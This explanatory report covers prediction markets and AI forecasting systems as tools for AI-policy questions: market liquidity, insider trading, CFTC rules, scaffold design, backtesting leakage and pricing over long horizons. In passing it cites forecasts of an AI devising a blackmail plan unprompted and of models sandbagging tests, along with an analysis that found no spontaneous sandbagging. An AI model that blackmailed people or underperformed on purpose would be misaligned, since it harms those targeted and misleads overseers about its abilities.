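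None of the contracts in these two surveys is about an AI accident, an AI law or a treaty. Alexander lists some questions that important disagreements depend on, including whether AI will be misaligned and whether selling American chips to China will help it win the AI race. He suspects that the platforms don't offer them because they take too long, are conditional or are hard to resolve, and because sports bets are much easier money. In the same survey, the question closest to a safety incident was on Metaculus, where no money is at stake. It was about when an AI would devise and carry out a blackmail plan without human prompting, and forecasters seemed confident that this would happen within three years.

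In 2021 Kalshi opened weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, the kind of market a public agency might want. They averaged $8,000 in volume, which Schwarz considers too little to be credible. One gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass a certain level, but the Omicron variant arrived a week later and the market resolved Yes. No hospital system or disease agency seems to have used the prices. Schwarz concludes that markets are useful for monitoring risks already in the news, because only big stories attract enough traders. An official shouldn't rely on them for the first warning of a new kind of AI incident.

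### Whether more money makes prices more accurate

Schwarz also tested the assumption behind large subsidies, that markets with more volume are more accurate. This was true of markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of his sample, on both platforms and for both useful and useless questions. Among shorter markets he found no statistically significant relationship. He suggests that popular topics attract badly informed bettors and that experts take time to arrive. Another possibility is that a few people account for most of the money in some markets, so high volume there would not reflect the views of many people.

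The result for longer markets is encouraging because most questions about AI policy would run for more than 90 days. But the result is a correlation, and questions that attract a lot of money may differ from the rest in other ways. A subsidy also might not attract the same traders as public interest does.

The platforms' growth has not helped much lately. Trading on the markets Schwarz calls useful peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 election and had fallen to about $466 million by early 2026. Trading in the median market fell more sharply, from $81,000 to $42,000. Accuracy improved until early 2025 and has since stalled. His charts show a slight decline that is not statistically significant.

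Schwarz has a commercial interest in these findings, since his company sells AI forecasts that compete with markets. His essay ends by predicting that people will ask Claude instead. He also decided which categories were useless and adjusted the sorting criteria until he was satisfied. But he built Google's current internal prediction market and calls himself an optimist about prediction markets. The counts of money and markets leave little room for bias. The accuracy trend is less certain, because the questions may have become harder since 2025. He tried to control for this by comparing similar markets on the same platform over time.

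### Insiders and manipulators

Even a liquid market can mislead if some of its traders know or control the answer. OpenAI fired an employee who used "confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to an internal message from Fidji Simo, the company's head of applications (Wired, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*). OpenAI has not named the employee or described the trades.

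There may have been many more cases of insider trading. Knibbs, in *OpenAI fired an employee for insider trading on prediction markets like Polymarket*, reports that the data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspected insider trades around OpenAI events. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) describes 13 newly created accounts that bet over $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI presented its web browser. These are suspicions based on timing. Kalshi has had more success in identifying people. Pollard (2026) reports that it traced about $4,000 of "near-perfect" bets on the YouTube star MrBeast's videos to an editor at his company, which fired the editor.

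Someone who only wants information from a market might welcome insiders. Alexander argues that insider trading hurts other traders but should only make prices more accurate. The platforms have used the same argument, and Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that they courted people with inside knowledge as a source of "signal". Twelve hours before the announcement of the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize, one large bet on the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado raised her probability on Polymarket from 4% to 73%. She won, and the trader had apparently found an early draft of the announcement on the prize's website. The case for insiders is stronger in AI safety, because companies know things about their models that governments do not. The price of a contract on the release of GPT-6.1 Astra might have fallen before the press learned that OpenAI was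 shelving it.

But twelve hours' notice is little use to someone planning a policy. Schwarz observes that many markets that seem to produce new information are only making private information public, usually on questions that resolve within weeks. The insiders' profits come from other traders and, in a subsidised market, from the sponsor too. A trader who expects to lose to an OpenAI employee will stay away or offer worse prices, making the market less liquid during the months when a forecast could have helped. So Alexander's argument is convincing for the price just before an announcement, but much less so for the price six months earlier.

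Some insiders can also change the outcome. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, ended a call with investors by reading a list of words because people had bet on whether he would say them. He called this trolling, and the market was worth about $50,000. Contracts on whether a company will announce AGI or delay a model have the same weakness, since a few people at the company can decide the result and may have much more than $50,000 at stake.

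People have more reason to manipulate the price alone if a government or charity acts on it. Sempere suggests that funders commit money in advance, such as $100 million against AI-enabled cyberattacks, and release it when a trusted forecast reaches 5%. If the forecast came from a market with a $1 million subsidy under Hanson's rule, raising the price from 1% to 5% would cost about $60,000, a small sum for anyone hoping to receive a share of the $100 million. Traders who wanted to push the price back would have to put up $2.3 million, and could make no more than the $60,000 the manipulator spent. The Manifold market that Alexander manipulated recovered within an hour, but he had pushed the price to 95%, where correcting it was far more profitable.

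### What US law allows

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates prediction markets in the United States. A "special rule" in federal law lets it ban contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity that is illegal under federal or state law, if it finds them contrary to the public interest (the rule is reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*). On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved detailed regulations for using this power, as The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026) reported.

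According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026), the CFTC will have 90 days to review a contract. It will consider factors including the value of the information in the price, the risk of manipulation and the possible misuse of confidential information. If it issues no order within the 90 days, the contract may stay listed. The regulations do not ban any subject outright, but the agency expects to reject nearly all contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war.

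A contract falls under the special rule only if the event that settles it is part of one of the listed activities. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the proposal that preceded the final regulations, uses the Strait of Hormuz as an example. A contract on whether Iran will start a conflict there involves war, but a contract on how much oil will pass through the strait does not, even though a war would affect the amount.

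By this test, a contract on whether terrorists will use AI in an attack would almost certainly be off limits. Contracts on an AI law or a treaty look much safer, since LexBlog lists elections and "occurrences of political activities" among the subjects the proposal left outside the special rule. A contract on whether an AI agent will break into a company's computers is harder to classify, because hacking is a crime but it isn't clear that a break-in nobody ordered is an unlawful activity. A sponsor could avoid the problem by asking about a consequence. The earlier draft question, on whether a company will withdraw or delay a model, settles on a business decision even if an illegal intrusion prompted it.

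A sponsor who takes the risk could lose the market before it finishes. Trading can continue during a review, and under the proposal, traders would have their positions closed out if the CFTC then banned the contract.

A separate problem is that several states say Kalshi and similar companies are running illegal gambling businesses, while the CFTC claims exclusive authority over event contracts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Nevada could regulate sports betting on these platforms. According to The Block, Kalshi's general counsel wrote on X that the new regulations undercut one of the states' main arguments. BTC-ECHO's *Wetten auf Krieg und Terror?* reports that California filed its own lawsuit on 2 December, that appeals courts have mostly ruled against the CFTC's position, and that observers expect the Supreme Court to settle the matter.

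The lawsuits are mainly about sports, but a victory for the states could also affect contracts on AI. New Hampshire's gambling law, which the CFTC cites as an example, covers risking anything of value on a future event outside the bettor's control. That would include a bet on an AI treaty.

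## Getting a forecast from an AI forecasting system

An official who finds no market on her question, or none with enough money in it, can get a probability from an AI forecaster within minutes. Most AI forecasters are ordinary language models, such as Claude or Gemini, inside a scaffold, which is a program that gives the model search tools, assigns sub-tasks and combines the answers. Several companies have described their designs, which share most of their steps.

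### From a question to a probability

Scott Alexander tried FutureSearch's system for his Astral Codex Ten post. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and he asked how likely the US rate of colds was to halve by 2040. After two minutes the system had started three sub-agents, read 16 websites, and begun researching whether an air-cleaning standard could spread to ordinary homes. After five minutes it returned a forecast of 7% and a list of 212 sources, which cost him $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one reads an ambiguity in the question. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but nobody can check the answer until 2040, and forecasters who read the same evidence can make the same mistake.

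The first step is to clarify the question. A careful forecaster would ask whether the total number of colds has to halve or the number of people who catch one each year. Alexander suggests telling an ordinary chatbot to rewrite a vague question and check the new version with the user before forecasting. The user should read that version closely, because the system will answer it as worded. FutureSearch's forecast was only 7%, partly because the United States does not routinely count colds, so a large fall would be hard to demonstrate. The 7% therefore reflects both the chance that the project succeeds and the chance that anyone could prove it. A forecast about AI incidents that companies can keep secret would have the same problem.

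The system then splits the question and searches for evidence. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) describes how the startup Cassi does this. A language model writes sub-questions and search queries. For the US-China treaty, the sub-questions might be whether the two governments are negotiating, whether the cryptographic checks exist yet and how long earlier arms-control treaties took. A commercial search service retrieves pages, and a filter keeps the relevant, recent ones.

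Forecasters also look for base rates, or how often similar events have happened. In one run on Kalshi's markets, FutureSearch gave this job to a separate research agent. Five others covered the current situation, the key factors, expert opinion, the case for Yes and the case for No. Giving each side its own agent makes the system less likely to stop searching once it finds a plausible story. The research and forecasts cost about 60 cents a question.

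Several models then read the research and give probabilities. In the version that Bastani and colleagues describe, Cassi used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and another model read their reasoning and produced the final forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that by July 2026 Cassi had refined how its system gathers and organises information but kept the overall design. FutureSearch's Kalshi run took the median of one forecast from Gemini and two from separate runs of Claude Opus, so a single extreme forecast could not move the result far.

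The startup Mantic asks its models for more than one number. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post by Mantic for a company that sells model training, explains the method for questions of the form "Will this happen before that date?" The model describes several scenarios that could lead to the event, gives each a weight *w*, and specifies how the probability builds up over time in each. The chance that the event happens by time *T* is

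$$P(T) = \sum_k w_k F_k(T)$$

where *F*ₖ(*T*) is the chance that it has happened by then in scenario *k*. Suppose the question is whether a company will withdraw a dangerous model. The forecaster gives 30% to a troubled scenario with an average wait of six months and 70% to a calm one with an average wait of ten years. If the event is equally likely at any moment within each scenario, the chance within a year is

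$$0.3\,(1-e^{-2}) + 0.7\,(1-e^{-0.1}) \approx 0.33$$

and the chance within two years is 42%. A forecaster that works this way can't give a later deadline a lower probability than an earlier one, a mistake that is easy to make when answering each question separately.

### Which steps matter

It isn't obvious that all these steps are necessary. Elon Musk's company xAI gave the question and some search tools to a preview of its model Grok 4.20, then averaged eight of its forecasts. In January 2026 this simple method was tied with Cassi's on ForecastBench. The two systems used different models, though, so the tie doesn't show that Cassi's extra steps were useless.

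Research seems to matter most. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch, interviewed in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, estimates that more than 80% of the work of forecasting is research and reasoning about the present. When his company began in 2023, its systems often had the basic facts wrong, and no clever forecasting method could make up for that. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that bots using more search providers scored better in one tournament (a correlation of 0.42), although no single provider gave a significant advantage. The correlation may arise partly because developers who work harder on search also work harder on the rest of their bots. Systems that search repeatedly, using what they have just found, also did better than systems that search once. The same post reports that 86% of the tournament's winners combined several forecasts, and estimates that good scaffolding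 is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models.

FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) gives a more controlled comparison. The company ran the same models with the same prompts through its own scaffold and through those sold by the models' developers. GPT-5.5 did better in its developer's scaffold, at about four times the cost. Claude Opus 4.8 did equally well in both at high effort, but at maximum effort it did worse in its developer's scaffold. The whole difference came from questions forecast 60 days ahead; at 30 days the two scaffolds tied. A scaffold that does as well as another on short-term questions may therefore do worse on longer-term ones, and 60 days is still very short for AI policy.

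### Learning from questions that have already resolved

Live tournaments are a slow way to improve a forecaster. A company that changes its prompt today has to wait months to find out whether the change helped, and by then the news, the questions and the competitors have changed too. FutureSearch instead relies on backtesting, which means testing its forecaster on questions that have already resolved while hiding everything published after a simulated forecast date. Its benchmark has 1,907 such questions, each with tens of thousands of web pages that the company saved before the question resolved. The forecaster can search only those pages, and it gets its score immediately. A full run costs about $2,000.

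The company compares two systems question by question to remove most of the noise from some questions being harder than others. Its own system leads the best single-model agent in its table by 0.010, with a margin of error of about 0.003. Halving that margin would take four times as many questions.

Even a test this large can hardly detect the errors that matter most for catastrophic risks. If an event has a 0.3% chance and the forecaster says 3%, the expected penalty is

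$$(0.03-0.003)^2 \approx 0.0007$$

which is less than a tenth of FutureSearch's lead. FutureSearch acknowledges the problem and plans to add more questions about unlikely events. It also concedes that a team can tune its system to its own benchmark without making it better at forecasting, and for this reason it treats live tournaments as the final test.

The main danger in backtesting is leakage, where information about the outcome reaches the forecaster. The model may have learned the outcome in training. When FutureSearch tested Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026, on questions dated October 2025, its forecasts appeared to use knowledge of later events. A search engine can also return a page with the wrong date, or an old page updated since. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on another system, calls enforcing a cut-off surprisingly hard, and the system's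 developers built a separate tool to detect violations.

The choice of questions can also leak information. If a tester in October collects resolved questions of the form "Will this happen by December?", nearly all the answers will be Yes, because those questions can resolve early only if the event happens. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by testing only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. It also used a language model to look for news stories that gave away the answer, and removed the affected questions.

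A small leak of answers can spoil a comparison between forecasting systems. If a system that would score 0.20 without the leak finds the answers to 5% of the questions and scores almost zero on those, its average improves to 0.19. That gain of 0.01 is as large as FutureSearch's lead over the next system, so a leak that helped only one of two systems could determine which looked better.

### Training on outcomes

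Resolved questions can also serve as training data. *OpenForecaster* explains that this is practical because a language model has no information about events after its training data ends, so it can be trained to predict those events without waiting for future ones to happen.

Turtel and colleagues, most of whom work at the startup Lightning Rod Labs, trained a fairly small model on 10,000 Polymarket questions. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model reasoned in writing and stated a probability. Its reward was the negative of its Brier score, so a more accurate forecast received a higher reward. This method, called reinforcement learning, has the model answer each question several times and then makes the reasoning behind the better-rewarded answers more likely. The questions came in date order,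 and the model was trained on each one only once because otherwise it would begin to memorise outcomes.

The standard version of this method made the model badly overconfident. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model sometimes answers 0.90 and sometimes 0.99. The reward for 0.99 is about 0.01 higher than for 0.90 if the event happens, and 0.17 lower if it doesn't. The loss is 17 times the gain, so it outweighs the gain on average even though it occurs only one time in ten, and a model trained on these rewards would learn to prefer 0.90. But the standard method divides each difference by the spread of rewards on that question, which makes the gain and the loss the same size. Training then moves the model towards 0.99 nine times for every time it moves it back. In one run, the model gave a probability of exactly zero that President Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press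 conference, while reasoning that the chance was "almost zero".

Without the division, the share of forecasts below 10% or above 90% fell from 39% to 8%. The model then sometimes produced gibberish or switched to Chinese, so the researchers added penalties for both. On 1,265 test questions, an average of seven forecasts from their best model scored 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1 and 0.151 for Polymarket's prices.

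Because good questions are scarce, that model also trained on 100,000 questions that a language model had written from news articles. *Future-as-Label* (2026), a later paper on Lightning Rod's method, reports better calibration from training on outcomes but warns that writing and resolving questions automatically may introduce biases or miss some subjects. *Curating the Future* found that training directly on generated questions made a model worse, and that the questions helped only after careful selection.

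Mantic trained a larger model, OpenAI's freely available gpt-oss-120b, on about 10,000 generated questions. Mantic ran its research agents first and stored their findings, so the model was trained only to turn evidence into probabilities. Training raised the model's score on a Metaculus tournament from 38.6 to 45.8, where answering 50% to every question scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. This put it slightly ahead of the best commercial models. Without Mantic's research and its tools for describing scenarios, training raised the score by only 3 points.

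This result may reflect leaked information, because Mantic's training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025 and the test tournament took place in the second quarter of 2025. Mantic reports that the model had not seen the test questions, but it could still have learned from the training questions what happened during or after the tournament, such as who held an office in the autumn. Turtel and colleagues ruled this out by starting every test forecast after the last training question had resolved. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a guide for the service that Mantic used, likewise splits events by date and excludes any that span the dividing date.

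### How the companies differ

Mantic and Lightning Rod have published the most about training their own models. Mantic still combines its model with others. Its best combination gave the trained model 40% of the weight and Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 20% each. Gemini and GPT-5 tend to give similar answers, so combining them helps little, whereas the trained model makes different mistakes. Mantic seems to have chosen these weights on the same questions it used for scoring, so they may work less well in the next tournament. Torchcast, a newer entrant on ForecastBench, also combines its own models with commercial ones. The runs that Cassi and FutureSearch have described used only commercial models, though Schwarz says FutureSearch can also use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. FutureSearch keeps the design of its main system secret, so users can read the system's sources and reasoning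 but can't check how it turns them into a number.

Preseen puts more emphasis on data. According to Agarwal (2026), in *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions*, it collects satellite images, government procurement records, diplomatic flight patterns and enrolments at international schools. Separate agents work from primary records, and the system reconciles their estimates. Agarwal led the investment in Preseen, so his account is partly promotional. He credits the company with flagging unusual Russian flights in December 2025 before anyone had reported them, but doesn't mention how many of its flags were false alarms. Data of this kind could help with questions about new data centres, but would help much less with questions about what a company's unreleased model did in a private test.

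The companies also sell to different customers. FutureSearch is open to the public and gives new users $20 of credit, enough for about four questions by Alexander's estimate. Preseen was still in early access in July 2026, with trials at hedge funds, a financial data and media company and an asset manager. Lightning Rod offers a model that runs on a single graphics processor. Its *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) says that the company can train the model for a client's field and install it on the client's cloud servers. An agency with confidential evidence about an AI company might need this, since it could not send the evidence to an outside service.

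### Combining AI research with markets

Many AI forecasters use market prices as evidence. When Cassi's forecast differs a lot from the market price, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. This step improved Cassi's score by nearly 0.01. *AIA Forecaster* reports that combining its system's forecast with the market price was more accurate than using the price alone, so the forecast contained information that the price did not.

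A model can also copy the market price. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it received. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but other evidence supports its concern. Dominus's *The Copier Line* (2026) counts 442 forecasters on ForecastBench that scored worse than the price they were given. An official who reads 20% on Polymarket and then gets 20% from an AI forecaster may be looking at the same evidence twice. She should also ask for a forecast made without the price.

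Some of the companies also trade. Turtel and colleagues simulated this by having their model bet on one contract per question, for or against, at a cent worse than Polymarket's price. It made $52 on $433 of bets, even though its forecasts were less accurate than the prices overall. Nearly all the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%. When the price was near 0% or 100%, the model did no better than chance. This is a reason to doubt that such a model could correct the price of an unlikely AI catastrophe.

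FutureSearch places real bets each week on large, mostly geopolitical markets and publishes the bets. Schwarz says the results fluctuate too much to prove anything. He also says that most AI systems making money on Polymarket do so by offering to trade with others, exploiting price differences or reacting first to news, none of which requires forecasting well. Profit also depends on the size and timing of bets. The Kalshi winnings of Preseen's co-founder are therefore weaker evidence of forecasting skill than they look. Trading income would also do little to encourage work on AI risk, because the platforms have few contracts on it. For its Kalshi run, FutureSearch also screened out markets where insiders might know or influence the answer, a rule that would exclude many contracts on AI companies.

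Alexander expects prediction markets to matter most for resolving disagreements between AI forecasters, which could arise from a company's bias, government interference or slanted training data. People could trust whichever AI wins money from the others, or use the market price regardless of who made each AI. Because research by AIs is cheap, hundreds of AI agents could bet on a question too obscure to attract human experts.

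Schwarz thinks that a market of AIs is an inefficient way to produce a forecast. Humans need a chance of profit to spend days on research, but an AI will do the work when asked. His co-founder Lawrence Phillips argued more fully in 2026 that a valuable question about AI is more like a research project than a bet. In a competitive market, many people do the same shallow work and have no reason to explain it. A group of AIs could divide the work, store the findings for later questions and let readers trace each claim to its source. It could also work on questions whose answers may never become public. Phillips would still use competition where it helps, for instance by having one AI attack another's conclusion. He would fund the work with grants because he thinks commercial funding could distort it. He concedes that a market's great advantage is that people can rarely accuse it of pushing an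 agenda.

FutureSearch already sells a modest version of this. It reconciles each forecast with forecasts on related questions before the user sees it, so that its answers about OpenAI's revenue and stock market listing, for instance, rest on the same assumptions. But a wrong assumption then affects every answer. In 2026, the US government restricted access to Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable, and Schwarz spent 12 to 16 hours combining 33 smaller forecasts into a model of how the dispute would end. Nearly all of them assumed that Americans would regain access before foreigners, but everyone regained it at the same time.

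Alexander and Phillips are partly talking about different tasks. Coordinated research is probably the better way to investigate a hard question, because somebody has to do the work before anyone can bet on it. A market is better at exposing a shared mistake, provided that the question resolves soon and enough money is bet on it, but many important questions about AI meet neither condition.

### The AI-strategy experiment

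Phillips spent a few days testing how much of his proposal AI systems could already carry out. He started with 12 broad questions, including whether the first superintelligent systems will be aligned and whether AI will lead to an extreme concentration of power and wealth. An automated pipeline broke these into narrower questions, then into forecasting questions with dates and criteria. He chose the three most promising forecasting questions for each broad question, and an agent built on Claude Opus wrote ten research questions for each of these 36. He picked the five sets of research questions that looked most interesting. One agent researched every question in those sets, another filled in what was missing, and a simple prompt turned the findings into a probability.

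Some of the forecasting questions would be useful to a policymaker. One is whether the United States and China will set up a joint working group by the end of 2027 to verify compliance with AI safety commitments. Another is whether a Western AI company will confirm by then that one of its models, unprompted, engaged in sandbagging (deliberately doing worse on a test than it could). A third is whether a federal court will strike down a state AI safety law by June 2028 on the grounds that federal law overrides it.

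Phillips gave each stage a rough score, where 10 means current systems can do the job as they are and 5 means they would need a lot of custom engineering.

| Stage | Mark out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Finding important questions that bear on AI strategy | 9 |
| Turning them into questions that can be forecast | 6.5 |
| Choosing what to research | 7.5 |
| Doing the research | 7 |
| Forecasting from the evidence | 6.5 |

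The faults he found are more informative than the marks. The forecasting questions often named outdated models or benchmarks that AI had already mastered, set deadlines too early to be interesting, or accepted evidence only from a needlessly narrow set of sources. An automated step had to correct these faults. On a broad question about whether AI will help people work out what is ethically best before it transforms the world, Gemini confused that ability with alignment until Phillips intervened. Some research plans gave too little space to outside events, and others gave too little to AI even when the outcome depended on it. Opus also tended to list experiments when the question needed an argument.

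In its forecast about sandbagging, Opus put too much weight on an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute of about 3,000 records of model behaviour, which had found no case of spontaneous sandbagging. If those records were a fair sample, the rate was probably below one in a thousand in the models studied. That is much weaker evidence about the more capable models that companies will release by the end of 2027.

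The experiment shows that AI systems can already help a human editor find and research questions about AI risk, but not that their probabilities are accurate. Phillips chose the most promising outputs, graded them himself and was hoping for grants to continue the work.

### The treaty forecasts

FutureSearch has continued to work on AI policy. Its documentation shows users how to forecast a grant's effect on the number of parliamentarians who back a campaign by ControlAI, a group concerned about AI risk. Mantic's account of its training covers geopolitics and current affairs in general and doesn't report results for AI questions separately. The two treaty forecasts that Alexander published were 2.2% from Preseen's system and 1% from FutureSearch.

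Alexander gave two reasons for setting these numbers aside. The first is that tests of superforecasters, human or AI, mostly use questions such as who will win the next election or whether two countries will go to war within a year. There is much less evidence on how well they predict events that are slow, affect a whole society or are very strange. The second is that AI experts, many of them safety advocates, have outperformed superforecasters at predicting the course of AI.

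Schwarz reports a similar doubt from one of the best human forecasters he has worked with. This forecaster expects to lose to FutureSearch's system on ordinary short-term questions, but to have a large advantage in a world that AI has transformed. Schwarz thinks AI will catch up there too, though he agrees that this is hard to test.

These doubts are a good reason not to treat the two forecasts as precise, but they don't suggest that the treaty is likely, because forecasters can overestimate as well as underestimate when a question is unfamiliar. The forecasts also don't confirm each other much, since both systems may rely on similar models and read the same news.

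The question's wording also limits what an official can learn from the forecasts. As Alexander reports it, the question has no deadline and combines several conditions. Suppose there were a 10% chance of any US-China treaty on AI, a 30% chance that such a treaty would slow AI down, and a 40% chance that a treaty that did so would use cryptographic checks. The combined chance would be 1.2%, even though a 10% chance of a treaty would be well worth preparing for. At a few dollars a forecast, the official can afford to ask about each condition separately, with a deadline, and find out which one keeps the probability so low.

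## Questions that take decades to resolve

The experts and superforecasters in the conditional trees study estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Their forecast's horizon, the time until the question resolves, was more than 75 years. Traders in a market on the same question would have to leave their money in place for most of a lifetime. AI forecasters don't have that problem, but they share some of the other difficulties of long horizons.

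### The cost of waiting

Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 3% chance of happening in the next ten years, and traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere. A No contract will probably pay $1, but over ten years the same money would have grown by 48% elsewhere. The contract is therefore worth

$$\frac{0.97}{1.04^{10}} \approx 0.66$$

or 66 cents today. By the same calculation, a Yes contract is worth about 2 cents. Since a Yes and a No together cost $1, nobody can buy No for 66 cents until Yes costs 34. At any Yes price between about 2 and 34 cents, a trader who knows the true probability has no reason to buy either contract. An official who took a price of 20 cents for a 20% risk would be overestimating it almost sevenfold. With a horizon of one year, the range is only about 3 to 7 cents.

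For a probability *p*, an outside return *r* and a horizon of *T* years, the range runs from

$$\frac{p}{(1+r)^T} \quad\text{to}\quad 1-\frac{1-p}{(1+r)^T}$$

and its width doesn't depend on the probability. At 4% a year it is 32 cents wide after ten years and 69 cents after thirty. For a contract that resolves at the end of 2100, it is more than 94 cents, so almost any price would be compatible with almost any risk.

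Traders can still trade with each other, but only if they disagree by a lot. For both sides of a ten-year contract to expect more than 4% a year, their probabilities must differ by at least 48 percentage points, compared with 4 points for a one-year contract. A trader can sell before the ten years are up, but she will profit only if others have moved the price by then, and they face the same costs.

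A long wait for resolution tends to push prices towards 50%. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) explains this with a model from Antweiler (2012). When Yes costs 20 cents, a trader ties up 20 cents to bet on the event and 80 cents to bet against it. Correcting a 2-cent error in the price therefore offers a 10% return on a bet for the event but only 2.5% on a bet against it, so traders correct prices that are too low more readily than prices that are too high. Above 50 cents, they correct prices that are too high more readily.

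Real prices show this pattern. In a 2013 study that Maresca summarises, Page and Clemen examined more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade. Prices were fairly well calibrated shortly before a market expired. Further from expiry, they were too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones, with errors of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points.

Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, estimate how much of the mispricing comes from the wait for a market to resolve. One of their examples is a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. Shares in No traded at around 96 cents for months, which implies a 4% chance that he would. But a buyer of No would have earned only about 4.2% for locking up money for most of the year, so traders had little reason to push the price higher.

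The two researchers collected Polymarket contracts in which one side stayed at 90 cents or more for a week and did not later collapse. Prices implied less certainty when these contracts were further from settlement. Correcting for the estimated cost of waiting removed 48–88% of that pattern. This may be an overestimate, because the method counts any remaining doubt about the outcome as a cost of waiting and excludes the contracts that collapsed, where doubt was justified. The estimate also can't be applied directly to questions about the 2030s, because no Polymarket contract has run for ten years.

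The error in long-term prices also depends on the subject, so a fixed correction would not work for all of them. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that prices on political questions are often too close to 50% on both Kalshi and Polymarket, and that calibration varies with the time left until resolution and the size of the trades. The price of a contract on an AI law or treaty would probably reflect both this bias and the cost of waiting.

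### Paying interest on positions

A platform can remove the cost of waiting by paying interest on open positions. Suppose it pays the same rate *r* that traders could earn elsewhere, and the price *n* of a No contract stays constant. A buyer who reinvests the interest will have *n*[(1 + *r*)ᵀ − 1] from it after *T* years, in addition to any payout. She does exactly as well as she would elsewhere if

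$$(1-p) + n\left[(1+r)^T-1\right] = n(1+r)^T$$

which simplifies to *n* = 1 − *p*. In the example, No is now worth 97 cents and Yes 3 cents, however long the wait.

Kalshi pays 3.50% a year on cash and open positions to users in the United States whose average monthly balance is at least $250. The rate varies and was 4.05% when Kalshi introduced it in October 2024. Interest of 3.50% would shrink the ten-year range from 2–34 cents to about 3–8 cents for a trader who could earn 4% elsewhere. The range would still be about 2–35 cents for a trader who expects 7% a year from shares.

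Polymarket was paying 4.00% in May 2026, but only on selected markets. Its published list that spring had 13 events, all about elections, national leaders or a ceasefire in Ukraine. None was about AI, and none ran beyond the 2028 presidential election. Polymarket pays from its own treasury and can change the rate or cap the total at any time. A trader considering a ten-year contract can't rely on either company's rate, although a cut would matter less if returns elsewhere fell too.

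It is too early to measure how these payments affect long-term prices, so Maresca simulated a market with language models as the traders. In the simulation, Maresca could set the true probability and give traders the same information whether the market resolved in four days or two years. The longer horizon added a bias of only 0.72 percentage points, whereas Antweiler's model predicts about 6. Paying interest removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy and raised the share of wealth that traders put into the two-year market from 17% to 62%, compared with 75% in the four-day market. Language models may trade more rationally than people, which could explain why the bias was so small. The benefit of interest is easier to believe, because it follows from simple arithmetic.

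Polymarket can also return some of a trader's money early when a question has several mutually exclusive answers. Suppose a market asks whether the first AI treaty will come in the 2030s, in the 2040s, or later or never. A trader who bets No on both decades is certain to win at least one bet, so Polymarket can convert the two bets into $1 in cash and a Yes on "later or never". Gebele and Matthes find that this feature reduces the discount on near-certain outcomes.

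### Catastrophes that prevent payment

Paying interest doesn't help with contracts on human extinction, because nobody who bet Yes could collect. The price will be close to zero, or somewhere in the wide range that the long wait for resolution allows, and either way it doesn't measure the risk. Play money doesn't solve this. The commenter who raised the objection on *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* had seen people describe bets against extinction as "free internet points, if I'm wrong I'm dead".

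Milder catastrophes leave somebody to collect, but they can change what the money is worth. Let *w* be the value of a dollar to a trader if the catastrophe happens, relative to a dollar if it doesn't. This includes the chance that she is alive and the platform can pay. Leaving aside the wait, a trader who puts the risk at *q* breaks even on a Yes contract at a price of

$$y = \frac{qw}{qw + 1 - q}$$

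If a dollar would be worth as much to a trader after a disaster as without it, the price she would pay for a Yes contract with a $1 payout equals the risk. If money would be worthless to her, as with extinction, she would pay nothing. For a 3% risk of a disaster that made a dollar worth a tenth as much to her, she would pay 0.3 cents. If AI caused mass unemployment and a dollar became three times as valuable to her, she would pay 8.5 cents for the same 3% risk, because the contract would work as insurance. An official can't work out the risk from the price without knowing how a disaster would change the value of a dollar to traders, which is different for each of them.

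Asking about large losses of life instead of extinction therefore solves only part of the problem. Suppose there is a 3% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, including a 2% chance of extinction. Even if everything kept working normally after the lesser disasters, a contract paying $1 would sell for about 1 cent. The same commenter pointed out that such a market leaves out the most likely cause of the event it asks about.

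A contract on the collapse of the dollar has a similar flaw if it pays in dollars. Paying in another currency would help if the platform held enough of it and survived the crisis. A platform can't usefully list a contract on its own failure. The problem also applies to very good outcomes. Sempere observes that traders have a reason to bet against unimaginable wealth, because the winnings from betting on it would mean little to them if it arrived.

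Two people can get around the collection problem if the sceptic pays first. He gives the worried person $100 now, and she repays a larger sum *R* in ten years if the catastrophe hasn't happened. She can then spend the money while it is still useful. At 4% a year, $100 now is equivalent to $148 in ten years, so the bet is fair to someone who puts the risk at

$$q = 1 - \frac{148}{R}$$

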